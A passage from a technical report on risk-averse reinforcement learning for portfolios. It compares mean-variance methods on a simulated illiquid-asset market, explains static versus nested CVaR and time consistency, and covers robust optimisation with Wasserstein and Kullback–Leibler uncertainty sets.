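The fourth method ignores risk, so it should have the highest mean return, but three risk-averse methods had higher means. It had evidently not found the best policy for its own criterion, so the table reflects how well each algorithm optimises more than how much return is lost by avoiding risk. Liu and colleagues also drew each result as a bell curve, while noting that the returns need not be normal. Because each slice has a 5% chance of default, a bell curve is most likely to misrepresent the lower tail.

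In *Risk-Averse Trust Region Optimization for Reward-Volatility Reduction*, Bisi, Sabbioni and colleagues (2019) kept Liu and colleagues' rates and probabilities but let the agent buy between 0 and 10 small units at each step. The policy is a neural network, and the reward is the change in cash. They also introduced a risk measure, reward volatility, which is the variance of single-step rewards around their long-run average. It gives an upper bound on the variance of the discounted total reward, but the bound is often loose. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bound is 10,000 times the reward volatility, while the true variance for independent rewards is only about 50 times the reward volatility. In the experiment, their method and Tamar and colleagues' method reached almost the same trade-offs between mean and variance, and the new method did better on reward volatility, the measure it was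 trained on.

*A Natural Actor-Critic Algorithm with Downside Risk Constraints* (Spooner and Savani, 2020) also changed the market. The rates are 1.05 and 1.25, the default probability is 10%, and cash grows by a factor of 1.005 per step. The rate rises with probability 0.1 and falls with probability 0.6, so it is high about a seventh of the time. Under the same interpretation as before, a slice is worth 0.945 on average if bought at the low rate and 1.125 if bought at the high rate, so even a risk-neutral agent now has to time its purchases. The risk measure is the lower partial moment, the average amount by which the reward falls short of a target. The agent maximises the mean while keeping an upper bound on this measure below a threshold. As intended, looser thresholds gave higher means, larger shortfalls and worse minimum outcomes. The paper compared no other method on this problem.

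The change of reward is easy to overlook. Suppose an agent with one unit of cash puts 0.2 into the illiquid asset, the investment pays 0.4 at maturity, and cash earns nothing.

| Reward | When the agent buys | When the slice matures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log growth of total wealth, the natural reading of Tamar and colleagues | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Change in cash (Bisi and colleagues) | −0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
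| Log growth of cash (Spooner and Savani) | −0.22 | 0.41 | 0.18 |

The total rewards are close, but the rewards at each step are not, and both later papers measure risk step by step. Under Bisi and colleagues' measure, the purchase itself counts as risk because its reward of −0.20 is far from the average. Spooner and Savani set the target to the expected reward for the current state and action, so only the uncertain payoff adds risk. They credit their logarithmic reward to Bisi and colleagues, who used the plain difference.

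Kato, Nakagawa and colleagues (2021), in *Mean-Variance Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Expected Quadratic Utility Maximization*, returned to Liu and colleagues' parameters, but with a starting capital of 1 instead of $100,000. Their agent minimises the average squared distance between the total reward and a fixed target $\zeta$. This average equals $(\zeta - J)^2 + V$, so as long as the mean stays below the target, no policy can have a higher mean than the minimising policy without also having more variance. The update is proportional to $(2\zeta R - R^2)\,z$, which is Liu and colleagues' update with $y$ held fixed.

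| Method and setting | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient on the mean only | 6.729 | 32.551 |
| Kato and colleagues, target 10 | 6.394 | 31.210 |
| Kato and colleagues, target 6 | 4.106 | 24.424 |
| Kato and colleagues, target 4 | 2.189 | 18.518 |
| Tamar and colleagues, variance limit 80 | 6.709 | 32.586 |
| Tamar and colleagues, variance limit 50 | 2.851 | 21.573 |
| Liu and colleagues, penalty 10 | 0.333 | 15.992 |
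| Liu and colleagues, penalty 100 | 0.316 | 15.883 |

Kato and colleagues conclude that their method gives more efficient portfolios than the others in almost all cases, but the settings of the other methods weaken that comparison. In Liu and colleagues' method, $y$ settles at the current mean plus $1/(2\lambda)$. With a penalty of 10 this is only 0.05 above the mean, so the agent tries to hit its own average and becomes very cautious. A penalty of about 0.26 would make the target-6 policy a resting point of this method too. The policy that ignores risk already satisfies the variance limit of 50, with a variance of 32.6 and a much higher mean, so the drop to 2.851 came from the algorithm failing to find a good policy rather than from the limit.

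### Why the numbers do not combine

Liu et al. and Kato et al. use the same rates and probabilities, but one paper reports a mean of 29.2 and a standard deviation of 1.2 for the policy gradient that ignores risk, while the other reports 6.7 and 5.7. Starting capital does not explain the gap. If the reward is a log return, capital has no effect on it. If the reward is the log of final wealth, capital adds a constant 11.5 to the mean and leaves the standard deviation unchanged.

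In Kato and colleagues' description, a slice pays its rate once, at maturity, so wealth can at most double every four steps. Over 50 steps, the total log return therefore cannot exceed about 8.7, or 20.2 with the log of the starting capital added. Liu and colleagues' means are all above 28, so they must have defined the payoff or the reward differently. A setting that matters in one version can also have no effect in another. The 2012 variance limit of 20 would bind in Kato and colleagues' version but never in Liu and colleagues', where even the policy that ignores risk has a variance of 1.4. Bisi and colleagues and Spooner and Savani add further rewards, actions and risk measures. Comparing methods across all of these versions would first require matching their risk levels in a single market.

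Spooner and Savani tested each trained policy over 10,000 episodes and Kato and colleagues over 100,000, while Liu and colleagues and Bisi and colleagues give no number for this problem. These episodes show how one trained policy's results vary with the market, but not how much the policy would change if training were repeated. None of the four papers describes repeated training on this problem. Kato and colleagues' results suggest that differences between training runs matter. Their mean of 6.394 and variance of 31.21 imply an average squared distance of 44.2 from the target of 10, but they list 53.4. With 100,000 episodes, chance cannot account for the difference, so the listed distance probably comes from a different policy or test than the mean and variance.

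### A default probability that never changes

In all five papers on the problem, the agent is trained and tested on the same simulated market, with the same default probability. Tamar and colleagues focus on inherent uncertainty and leave the parameters to be learned, but an agent trained only on a simulator learns the simulator's default probability, even if it differs from the real one.

Even a small error in the default probability would matter. With Liu and colleagues' parameters, an illiquid slice at the low rate beats cash on average only if the default probability is below 8.7%. An agent trained at 5% and tested at 10% would keep buying an asset that now returns less than cash on average. At the high rate, the break-even probability is about 50%, so the same error would do little harm. This test would require changing one number in the simulator. Bisi and colleagues list testing on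 data from outside the training distribution as future work.

In a second experiment, Kato and colleagues used market data instead of a simulator, and the agent divided wealth among portfolios of US shares, with no illiquid asset. They tested on monthly returns from July 2000 to June 2020 and reported the annualised ratio of mean return to standard deviation. On 48 industry portfolios, their three settings had ratios between 0.55 and 1.82 in the first ten years, compared with 0.41 for equal weights. In the second ten years, their ratios were between 0.53 and 0.60, compared with 0.79 for equal weights.

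## Risk measured at the end or at every step

The papers on the illiquid asset differ in whether they measure risk on the total reward or at each step. The same choice arises for CVaR and strongly affects how cautious an agent becomes.

A static risk measure assesses the total cost once, while a dynamic one consists of a separate risk measure for each date, which assesses the remaining costs given what the agent knows by then. *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Convex Risk Measures* (Coache and Jaimungal, 2022) divides earlier work on risk-averse learning in the same way.

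### The nested recursion

A dynamic risk measure is time-consistent if its assessments at different dates never contradict each other. If two sequences of costs are identical until tomorrow, and the first will be no riskier than the second tomorrow whatever happens in between, then the first must be no riskier today.

In 2010 Andrzej Ruszczyński showed what form such a measure has to take. Ruszczyński and Çavuş, in *Risk-Averse Optimal Paths*, add two mild conditions: a cost the agent already knows adds to the risk one for one, and a sequence of zero costs has no risk. Writing $Z_t$ for the cost at time $t$, the risk of all costs from $t$ to $T$ is then

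$$\rho_{t,T}(Z_t,\dots,Z_T) = Z_t + \rho_t\Big(Z_{t+1} + \rho_{t+1}\big(Z_{t+2} + \cdots + \rho_{T-1}(Z_T)\cdots\big)\Big).$$

Each $\rho_t$ is a one-step measure that converts an uncertain cost at the next date into a certain cost now. The calculation starts with the last cost and works backwards, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, but with a risk measure in place of the average. If every $\rho_t$ is the mean, nesting changes nothing, because the average of the conditional averages is the overall average, but CVaR doesn't have this property.

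Suppose an investment loses 1 with probability 0.1 in every period, independently, and the criterion is CVaR at the 10% level, the average loss over the worst 10% of outcomes. Over two periods, the total loss is 2 with probability 1%, 1 with probability 18% and 0 otherwise. The worst 10% of outcomes are the 1% with a loss of 2 and another 9% with a loss of 1, so the static CVaR is (0.01 × 2 + 0.09 × 1) / 0.1 = 1.1. The nested calculation starts with the second period, where the CVaR is 1 whatever happened in the first. It then adds this 1 to the first period's loss and takes the CVaR of the sum, which is 2.

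Over twelve periods, the average total loss is 1.2, the static CVaR is about 3.3 and the nested CVaR is 12. The nested CVaR equals the worst possible loss, which has a probability of one in a trillion. CVaR is the highest expected loss over a set of reweighted probabilities. For the worst 10%, static CVaR lets the probability of any outcome rise at most tenfold. Nested CVaR allows a tenfold increase in every period, so over twelve periods the probability of a sequence of outcomes can rise by a factor of $10^{12}$.

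Nested CVaR can also be lower than static CVaR. Suppose the market enters one of two states with equal probability. In one, the investor loses 60 with probability 2%, and in the other, 10 with probability 18%. The static CVaR of the worst 10% is 15. The conditional CVaRs in the two states are 12 and 10, so the nested CVaR is 12. The two criteria rank risks differently, and no single factor converts one to the other.

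### Plans that the agent will not keep

A plan that is best under a static risk measure can stop looking best halfway through. In essence, the agent in Coache and colleagues' two-period example has a 90% chance of gaining at least 1. It has a 10% chance of reaching a state where it can choose between a sure result of 0 and a gamble that gains 1 with probability 90% and loses 2 with probability 10%.

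If the agent plans to gamble, the worst 10% of all outcomes are a loss of 2 (1%) and a gain of 1 (9%), which average to a gain of 0.7. If it plans to take the sure result, they average 0, so the gamble is the better plan at the start. But if the agent reaches the state and applies the same criterion again, the worst 10% of the gamble is a loss of 2, and the sure result is better. The choice changes because the worst 10% measured at the start covers everything that can happen in that state, so only the average there matters, while the worst 10% measured in the state covers only the worst tenth of what can happen there.

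An agent that sticks to its original plan follows a precommitment strategy. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021) compares three ways of handling a similar problem. Applying CVaR of the worst 10% again at each date produces the reversal. Precommitment avoids the reversal by changing the share of worst outcomes that CVaR averages. In the paper's example, the share goes from 10% at the start to 100% in the later state, where CVaR is the plain mean. Nested CVaR keeps the share at 10% but applies it to the later risk values instead of the full distribution of future results. In the example, it chooses a sure loss of 4 over an extremely small chance of losing 5.

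Something similar happens with a portfolio. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000) showed that the CVaR of the worst 10% of a loss $L$ is

$$\min_q \Big\{ q + \tfrac{1}{0.1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(L-q,\,0)\big] \Big\}.$$

The best $q$ is the loss at the edge of the worst 10%. With $q$ fixed, the investor minimises the expected amount by which final wealth falls short of a target, the starting wealth minus $q$. Investors who can no longer reach the target care only about the average, so they should hold the asset with the highest expected return, however volatile it is. Investors just above the target should be careful. Because the best choice depends on current wealth, a policy that observes only time and prices cannot follow this strategy, even when returns are independent.

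### The case for each criterion

The main argument for a static measure is that it applies to final wealth, which is what most investors care about. A static measure such as "the average loss in the worst tenth of years" is also easy to understand. Rudloff, Street and Valladão acknowledge in *Time consistency and risk averse dynamic decision models* that many practitioners avoid the recursive objective because it is complex and has no obvious interpretation.

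The main argument for a dynamic measure is that the agent will keep to its plan. Rudloff and colleagues call a policy time-consistent if and only if the investor will implement the decisions planned for later, and they argue that a plan without this property is suboptimal. In the example above, the agent chose its first move expecting to gamble later. If it then refuses the gamble, it based its first move on a plan it did not follow. This argument is strongest when somebody can change the plan partway through, such as a fund manager or a team that retrains its model every month. A trained network that runs unchanged until the end of the horizon is precommitted by default.

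Time consistency alone doesn't determine the risk criterion. In *Time and Dynamic Consistency of Risk Averse Stochastic Programs*, Shapiro and Pichler (2016) call the principle that a later stage should not change the original policy rather vague, because it leaves open which criterion applies at each stage. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) constructs, for any policy that no other policy uniformly beats, nested risk measures under which that policy is time-consistent. Calling a policy time-consistent is therefore informative only if the risk measure is also specified. *Time consistency of the mean-risk problem* (2018) shows that the family of mean-risk problems is time-consistent if the investor wants only an efficient combination of mean and risk at every date, rather than one fixed trade-off between them.

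### Independent returns leave a one-period problem

The following derivation is this report's own. Suppose returns are independent over time, trading is free, and the investor neither borrows nor sells short. Suppose also that the one-step risk measure is coherent, as CVaR is. Under a coherent measure, risk is proportional to the size of the position, and adding a guaranteed cost raises the risk by exactly that cost.

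Let $y$ be wealth, $R$ the portfolio return over the coming period, and $v$ the next period's risk per unit of wealth. The cost of the coming period is $-yR$, and the remaining risk after it is $y(1+R)v$. The cost-to-go is the sum:

$$-yR + y(1+R)v = y\,\big[v - R(1-v)\big].$$

The investor cannot lose more than everything, so $v$ is at most 1. Leaving aside the case where total loss is certain, $1-v$ is positive and the risk of the cost-to-go is

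$$y\,\big[v + (1-v)\,\rho(-R)\big].$$

The weights affect only $\rho(-R)$, so the best weights are the same as for an investor with one period left. The result is again proportional to wealth, so the same argument applies at every earlier date. If returns also have the same distribution in every period and $m$ is the lowest one-period risk, the risk per unit of wealth over $T$ periods is $1-(1-m)^T$. The investor can therefore solve each period separately, as with logarithmic utility.

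If cash earns nothing, putting a share $a$ of wealth into a risky portfolio has a one-period risk of $a\,\rho(-R)$, which is linear in $a$. An investor minimizing this risk should therefore hold either all cash or no cash, and a small change in the CVaR level can switch the choice from one to the other.

The nested value also depends strongly on the length of a period, as the formula shows. In the simulated market of Coache and colleagues, three assets grow at 3%, 6% and 9% a year with volatilities of 6%, 12% and 18%, and each pair's random movements have a correlation of 0.2. The table shows the nested CVaR of the worst 10% for an investor who holds 80%, 15% and 5% in these assets for one year, with the portfolio's return treated as lognormal.

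| Periods in the year | Nested CVaR of the worst 10% (loss as a share of wealth) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6% |
| 4 | 15% |
| 12 | 27% |
| 52 | 50% |
| 252 | 79% |

The market and the portfolio are the same in every row, and the static value stays at about 6%. The chance that this portfolio loses 27% in a year is less than one in a billion. Average returns also matter less over shorter periods. The tail loss, excluding the average return, is about nine times the average return over a month and more than forty times over a day. With daily periods, a nested criterion at this level therefore selects something close to the portfolio with the lowest variance.

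### Learning the risk with a scoring function

To train a policy on a nested criterion, the agent needs the risk-to-go in every state it visits. Coache and Jaimungal's 2022 algorithm estimates this value by nested simulation, simulating many possible next steps from each visited state and averaging the worst ones. For 1,000 episodes of 12 periods, with 100 extra steps per state, this takes 1.2 million simulated steps. An average of the worst 10% uses only ten of the 100 steps from each state. The method also needs a simulator, because historical data contain only one continuation from each state.

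Coache and colleagues avoid the extra simulation by using a property of statistics known as elicitability. A statistic is elicitable if some scoring function has its lowest average exactly at the true value. The mean is elicitable because it minimises the average squared error, so a network can learn it from single observations. CVaR is not elicitable by itself. But it becomes elicitable together with value-at-risk (VaR), the loss at the edge of the worst outcomes. For CVaR of the worst 10%, one such score for a guess $a_1$ of the VaR, a guess $a_2$ of the CVaR and an observed cost $y$ is, after rearranging,

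$$S = \log\frac{a_2+C}{y+C} + \frac{a_1 + \frac{1}{0.1}\max(y-a_1,0) - a_2}{a_2+C},$$

where $C$ is a constant large enough to keep $y+C$ and $a_2+C$ positive.

The first two terms in the numerator are the expression that Rockafellar and Uryasev minimise. For portfolio A from the first section, with 0.2 in place of 0.1, the average of this expression is 10.5 if the guess for the VaR is 0 and 12 if the guess is 12. Its minimum, at a guess of 6, is 9, which is the CVaR of the portfolio's worst 20%. Given the correct VaR, the average score is lowest when $a_2$ equals the CVaR.

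The algorithm alternates between updating a critic, which estimates risk, and an actor, which is the policy network. The critic has one network for the VaR and another for the amount by which the CVaR exceeds it. The second network can output only positive numbers, so the estimated CVaR never falls below the estimated VaR. Both networks learn from the observed cost plus an estimate of the risk at the next date, which comes from a slowly updated copy of the critic to keep training stable. The algorithm then updates the actor to lower the estimated risk. Only steps whose cost-to-go exceeds the VaR affect this update. At the worst-10% level, these are about a tenth of all steps, so Coache and colleagues use ten times as many episodes there.

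In a trading test with a known solution, the new method and nested simulation learned similar policies, and the new method trained in about 5 hours instead of 9. The paper also proves that large enough networks can approximate the risk-to-go to any accuracy, though training may not find them, and errors at later dates carry over into estimates for earlier dates. Coache and Jaimungal's robust method keeps the scoring-function critic but replaces each one-step risk measure with its worst case over an uncertainty set.

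### The portfolio experiment

Coache and colleagues ran their portfolio experiment in three simulated markets. The first, described above, has three assets with independent returns and 12 monthly periods. The agent minimises nested CVaR at different levels. The table lists the estimated risk of each trained policy per unit of starting wealth, over 14 training runs. Negative numbers are gains.

| Criterion used in training | Mean cost | Nested CVaR, worst 90% | Nested CVaR, worst 10% |
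|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 99% | −0.101 | −0.006 | 0.641 |
| Worst 95% | −0.097 | −0.021 | 0.518 |
| Worst 90% | −0.058 | −0.024 | 0.295 |
| Worst 10% | −0.046 | −0.011 | 0.267 |

Each policy does best on the criterion it was trained on. More cautious agents put more into the least volatile asset, and their final results vary less. As the derivation predicts, the learned weights do not depend on time or prices, because the returns do not.

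The formula $1-(1-m)^T$ gives an independent check on the network's estimates. For the best portfolio at the worst-10% level, the formula gives about 0.268, and the network's estimate is 0.267. For holding only the third asset, the formula gives 0.64, which matches the first row. The estimates for milder criteria are less accurate. The table lists an expected gain of 10.1%, but no policy in this market can exceed 9.4%, the average growth of the third asset. For the worst 90%, the formula gives a best value of about −0.003, and the network's estimate is −0.024. Errors of this size are as large as some of the differences between rows, so the ranking of the policies is more reliable than the individual numbers.

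In the second market, prices return towards a trend, and the agent learned to buy assets priced below it. More risk-averse agents had narrower distributions of final profit, but their lower tails barely improved. Coache and colleagues attribute this to the setup, which forces the agent to stay fully invested even when every asset is above its trend. After they added a riskless asset with zero interest, greater risk aversion reduced both tails. Policies trained at similar CVaR levels then had very different results. This fits the all-or-nothing effect of cash in the derivation, although returns in this market are not independent.

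For the third market, the researchers fitted a model to daily prices of eight US stocks and used it to simulate years divided into 24 periods. At mild levels, the agent favoured volatile stocks with high fitted returns, such as American Airlines and Carnival. At strict levels, it moved to Amazon, Facebook, IBM and Intel. All the portfolios held several stocks.

The experiment shows that an agent can learn a nested criterion without nested simulation and that its portfolio weights respond sensibly to the CVaR level. It does not test whether time consistency is worth having, because it includes no agent that optimizes a static criterion. Coache and colleagues leave the comparison with precommitment strategies to future work.

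### Static and dynamic policies over 252 days

*Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (Zhang and Godin, 2026) makes that comparison for a related problem. Each agent sells a one-year call option on a basket of four bank stocks, which pays out if the basket ends above 100 dollars. The agent trades the stocks daily for 252 days to offset the risk, with trading costs of 0.1%. One agent minimises static CVaR of the final loss, and others minimise nested CVaR with six different scoring functions. The table compares the static agent with the nested agent that uses the logarithmic score above. Both were trained to minimise CVaR over the worst 5% of outcomes and tested on 10,000 simulated paths. The option costs about 12 dollars at the start.

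| Result in dollars | Static agent | Nested agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mean profit | 0.22 | −1.11 |
| Standard deviation | 2.64 | 1.71 |
| CVaR of the worst 5%, one-year option | 4.16 | 4.89 |
| CVaR of the worst 5%, 8 months left | 4.22 | 3.94 |
| CVaR of the worst 5%, 6 months left | 4.35 | 3.64 |
| CVaR of the worst 5%, 2 months left | 4.63 | 3.58 |

The static agent has the lower risk over the full year, which is what it was trained for. The nested agent has the lower risk when the test starts with eight months or less to go. Zhang and Godin attribute the difference to the static agent's larger stock holdings. It holds more stock to earn the average return on shares and uses the expected profit as a buffer against losses at expiry, which makes its results more volatile before then.

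The lower rows show that, as the theory predicts, the static plan is not best for an investor who starts later. They don't show that nested CVaR is the best criterion for those shorter horizons, because a static agent trained for a six-month horizon might do better than both. At the strictest level, the worst 1%, the static agent did worse even on its own criterion, with a CVaR of 9.42 against 8.77 for the best nested agent. Zhang and Godin suspect that there were too few extreme samples to train it properly.

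The nested risk values are very large. At the worst-5% level, the critic with the logarithmic score estimates a nested risk of 137 dollars, about eight times the static agent's risk. Across all levels and scoring functions, the nested risk is about 5 to 19 times the static risk. A loss of 137 dollars is not a realistic forecast for a 12-dollar option, but the agent's stock positions follow the usual pattern for someone who has sold a call option.

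The choice of scoring function affects the accuracy of the risk estimate. Zhang and Godin checked their estimates by training a separate critic with nested simulation. For the agent trained with a logarithmic score, this critic estimated the risk at 150 dollars, 9% above the original estimate. For an agent trained with a score that levels off for large losses, it estimated 154 dollars, compared with an original estimate of only 108. Scores that level off gave better hedging results at the worst 1%, where extreme samples are rare and can destabilise training. These rankings come from one training run per setting, with one fixed random seed.

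Large risk values also make training harder, because the logarithmic score flattens as the risk estimate grows, and the nested risk becomes much larger over 252 steps. Zhang and Godin train the critic backwards in blocks of days and subtract a constant from the risk values in each block. The subtraction does not change the best actions, because adding a sure amount to every outcome shifts the CVaR by the same amount. They also use separate networks for each day, whereas Coache and colleagues used a single pair of networks with time as an input for their 12 or 24 periods. Training tended to diverge when Zhang and Godin left out the subtraction or used one network for all days.

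## Sets of plausible models and when they change the portfolio

The nested risk of 137 dollars for a 12-dollar option is easier to understand as the expected loss in a market much worse than the simulated one. Every CVaR can be read this way, so an agent that minimises CVaR already guards against some errors in its model. Adding an uncertainty set may not change the portfolio further. One common construction raises the estimated risk but leaves every weight unchanged.

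### Risk aversion as protection against reweighted models

Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal (2011), in *The 1/N investment strategy is optimal under high model ambiguity*, use the standard formula for CVaR of the worst share $q$ as a worst case over reweighted models:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}(L) = \max\Big\{\mathbb{E}[L Z] \;:\; \mathbb{E}[Z]=1,\; 0 \le Z \le \tfrac1q\Big\},$$

where $L$ is the loss and $Z$, which cannot exceed $1/q$, is the factor by which the probability of each outcome changes. To make the expected loss as large as possible, raise the probability of the worst outcome to its cap, then that of the next worst, and so on until the probabilities add up to one.

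Take a portfolio with four possible results and a CVaR of the worst 10%, which allows a tenfold increase.

| Market | Loss | Reference probability | Highest allowed probability | Probability in the worst model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 30% | 5% | 50% | 50% |
| Slump | 10% | 15% | 100% | 50% |
| Normal | −5% | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Boom | −15% | 30% | 100% | 0% |

Under the reference model, the portfolio gains 4% on average. Its worst 10% of outcomes consist of the crash and a third of the slump, with an average loss of (0.05 × 30 + 0.05 × 10) / 0.1 = 20%. Under the worst model, the crash and the slump each have probability 0.5, so the average loss is also 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 10 = 20%.

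The CVaR therefore bounds the expected loss across a whole set of markets. If the true probabilities are 20% for a crash, 40% for a slump, 30% for normal conditions and 10% for a boom, the expected loss is 7%, well under the 20% bound. The bound no longer applies once a probability exceeds its cap. With a 60% chance of a crash and a 40% chance of a slump, the expected loss is 22%.

Some risk criteria have no such interpretation. One is the mean loss plus $b$ standard deviations, because its factor, $Z = 1 + b\,(L - \text{mean})/\text{standard deviation}$, can be negative. In the example, the standard deviation is 11.1%, and with $b=2$ the boom gets a factor of about −1. But no probability model has negative probabilities, and the criterion would penalise the portfolio for a larger gain in a boom.

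### The same result for decision processes

Osogami (2012), in *Robustness and Risk-Sensitivity in Markov Decision Processes*, proved two results of this kind for problems with many steps. Minimising a risk measure applied at every step, if it is built from certain coherent measures, is equivalent to minimising the expected cost under the worst plausible transition probabilities. The other result concerns exponential utility, the criterion behind the entropic risk measure of Nass and colleagues. Here Osogami found an equivalence with a robust problem that has no hard limit on the models but charges a penalty for their Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference model. For a single loss, with $P$ the reference model, the identity is

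$$\frac1k \log \mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{kL}\big] = \max_Q \Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[L] - \frac1k\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)\Big\}.$$

With losses in per cent and $k = 0.1$, the worst model for the four-outcome portfolio assigns probabilities of 56% to the crash, 23% to the slump, 17% to normal conditions and 4% to the boom. The expected loss under this model is 17.8%, and subtracting the penalty of 12.0% gives an entropic risk of 5.8%.

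*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) shows that the static CVaR of the total cost equals the expected cost under the worst modelling errors within a fixed limit. The errors multiply the transition probabilities at each step by some factor, and the product of these factors along the whole path cannot exceed $1/q$. Nested CVaR instead applies the limit to each step separately.

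A set that renews in this way is rectangular, meaning that the worst model in one state places no restriction on the worst model in another. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives a simple check: no unknown parameter may appear in the transitions out of more than one state. Rectangularity makes robust problems tractable because the agent can solve them backwards, one state at a time. The same text shows that it is, in some sense, the weakest assumption that guarantees this.

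Rectangular sets can be too pessimistic for portfolios, because the most natural doubt about a market concerns a quantity that stays fixed over time, such as a stock's average return. Suppose stocks A and B each return 1% a month on average in the reference model, but the investor suspects that one of them actually returns −1%. The investor plans to hold A for six months and then B for six months. If the same stock is bad all year, the expected total return is about zero whichever stock it is. A rectangular set also allows A to be bad in the first half and B in the second, so the worst-case expected total is about −12%.

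In a static formulation of the robust problem, one model applies for the entire horizon, while in a game formulation, an opponent picks the next transition probabilities at each step after seeing the state. Li and Shapiro (2023) set out the connections between the two in *Rectangularity and duality of distributionally robust Markov Decision Processes*. A policy trained on a nested risk measure solves the game, so it may be more cautious than an investor who faces a single unknown average return would want.

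### Losses that the reference model leaves out

Suppose the four-outcome market can also collapse and lose 60%, but the reference model gives the collapse zero probability. CVaR does not account for it, as with the crash in the driving example of the first section, because reweighting cannot give probability to an outcome that had none.

Ganguly and Křetínský (2026), in *Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty*, demonstrate the problem for the entropic value-at-risk, which is the largest expected loss over all models within a given Kullback–Leibler divergence of the reference. They added a disaster with zero probability under the reference model to a small example and raised its loss from 50 to 1,000. The entropic value-at-risk did not change, but the worst expected loss over a Wasserstein ball, the set of distributions within a given Wasserstein distance of the reference, rose by 807.5. This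 is 85% of the added loss, so the worst model must give the disaster an average probability of about 85% over this range. The radius was therefore very large, and a practical one would produce a much smaller effect.

A Wasserstein ball includes the missing outcome because its tolerance limits how far outcomes move on average, not how much their probabilities change. Moving the entire 5% crash probability from a loss of 30% to a loss of 60% moves outcomes by an average of 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 percentage points. At a tolerance of 1.5 points, the CVaR of the worst 10% therefore rises from 20% to (0.05 × 60 + 0.05 × 10) / 0.1 = 35%. This 15-point increase is the tolerance divided by $q = 0.1$.

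### A Wasserstein ball around the returns of all assets

With several assets, the researcher must choose which distribution to center the ball on. Pflug and colleagues center it on the joint distribution of the losses of all $N$ assets, for an investor who chooses weights once and may sell short. The derivation is shortest for the Wasserstein distance of order 2, which is the square root of the smallest average squared movement.

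Suppose the alternative model changes the loss of asset $i$ by a random amount $\delta_i$, so that the portfolio's loss changes by $\sum_i w_i\delta_i$. The ball requires $\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[\sum_i\delta_i^2]} \le \kappa$, where $\kappa$ is the tolerance. Under the dual formula, the risk can rise by at most $\mathbb{E}[Z\sum_i w_i\delta_i]$, with $Z$ taken from the alternative model. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality across assets and then across outcomes gives

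$$\mathbb{E}\Big[Z\sum_i w_i\delta_i\Big] \;\le\; \|w\|_2\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\,|Z|\,\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\delta_i^2}\,\Big] \;\le\; \|w\|_2\; C\,\kappa, \qquad C = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[Z^2]},$$

where $\|w\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of squared weights. For CVaR, $Z$ equals $1/q$ on the worst share $q$ and zero elsewhere, so $C = 1/\sqrt q$, or about 3.16 for the worst 10%.

One alternative model reaches this bound. It sets $\delta_i = \kappa\, w_i Z/(C\|w\|_2)$, with $Z$ now taken from the reference model. In other words, it leaves all but the worst tenth of outcomes alone and adds losses there, in proportion to how much of each asset the investor holds. The worst-case risk is therefore exactly

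$$\max_{\text{models in the ball}} \rho \;=\; \rho_{\text{reference}}(w) + C\kappa\,\|w\|_2 .$$

The penalty depends on how concentrated the weights are, not on any property of the assets. The table shows the penalty for a ten-asset market, with CVaR taken over the worst 10% of outcomes and a tolerance of one percentage point.

| Holdings | $\|w\|_2$ | Added risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100% in one asset | 1 | 3.2% |
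| 50% in each of two | 0.707 | 2.2% |
| 20% in each of five | 0.447 | 1.4% |
| 10% in each of ten | 0.316 | 1.0% |
| 150% in one, −50% in another | 1.58 | 5.0% |

### Why the best portfolio tends to equal weights

When the weights add up to one, the sum of their squares is $1/N + \sum_i (w_i - 1/N)^2$, which is smallest at equal weights. The penalty grows in proportion to the tolerance $\kappa$, while the reference risk does not depend on it. Any portfolio with unequal weights therefore does worse than equal weights once $\kappa$ is large enough, and the best portfolio converges to $1/N$ as $\kappa$ grows.

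The speed of convergence depends on the choice of distance. For the Wasserstein distance of order 1, which adds up the movements of the assets, the penalty contains the largest absolute weight in place of $\|w\|_2$, and for CVaR the constant $C$ is $1/q$. In the example below, two uncorrelated assets have normally distributed returns with mean zero and volatilities of 10% and 30% a year. An investor who minimises the CVaR of the worst 10% without robustness puts 90% in the less volatile one. The table shows the tolerance, as a yearly return, at which each less extreme portfolio becomes the best.

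| Share in the calmer asset | Tolerance, order 2 | Tolerance, order 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 0% |
| 80% | 7.6% | 1.8% |
| 70% | 18.5% | 3.1% |
| 60% | 44.7% | 3.9% |
| 50% | never reached exactly | 4.4% |

Under order 1, any small step away from equal weights raises the largest weight, which raises the penalty in proportion to the step. Above some finite tolerance, this increase outweighs any reduction in reference risk, so equal weights are best. Under order 2, the penalty is flat at equal weights, so a small step adds almost nothing to it and the best portfolio always keeps a slight tilt away from equal weights.

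Pflug and colleagues found the same contrast numerically, using weekly returns from 2007 to 2010 on seven indices covering shares in the United States, Europe, Japan and China, US government bonds, gold and property. With CVaR and order 1, equal weights became exactly optimal at a tolerance of 0.026, well below the 0.073 at which their theorem guarantees it. With the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation and order 2, the weights came close to equal but never seemed to become equal.

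These tolerances are large compared with the errors an investor could plausibly suspect. A tolerance of 0.026 allows weekly returns to move by 2.6 percentage points on average, summed over seven indices, while an index that gains 8% a year gains about 0.15% a week. In the two-asset table, the worst model for the 60% portfolio under order 2 makes the calmer asset lose a further 118% of its value in the worst tenth of years, which is impossible for a share. The ball includes such returns because the formula doesn't limit them. *A Review on Ambiguity in Stochastic Portfolio Optimization* (Pflug and Pohl, 2017) describes a version that restricts returns to a specified range, but the simple penalty may not hold for that version.

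The theorem also depends on the distance used to define the set. Pflug and colleagues note that their results do not ensure convergence to equal weights for a Kullback–Leibler set. The models in such a set can only reweight the reference model's scenarios, and as the tolerance grows, the worst-case model concentrates its probability on the worst scenario. If asset A loses 5% and asset B loses 40% in a crash, and both gain in every other scenario, the best portfolio at a high tolerance is A alone.

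### Cash, unequal doubt and unknown correlations

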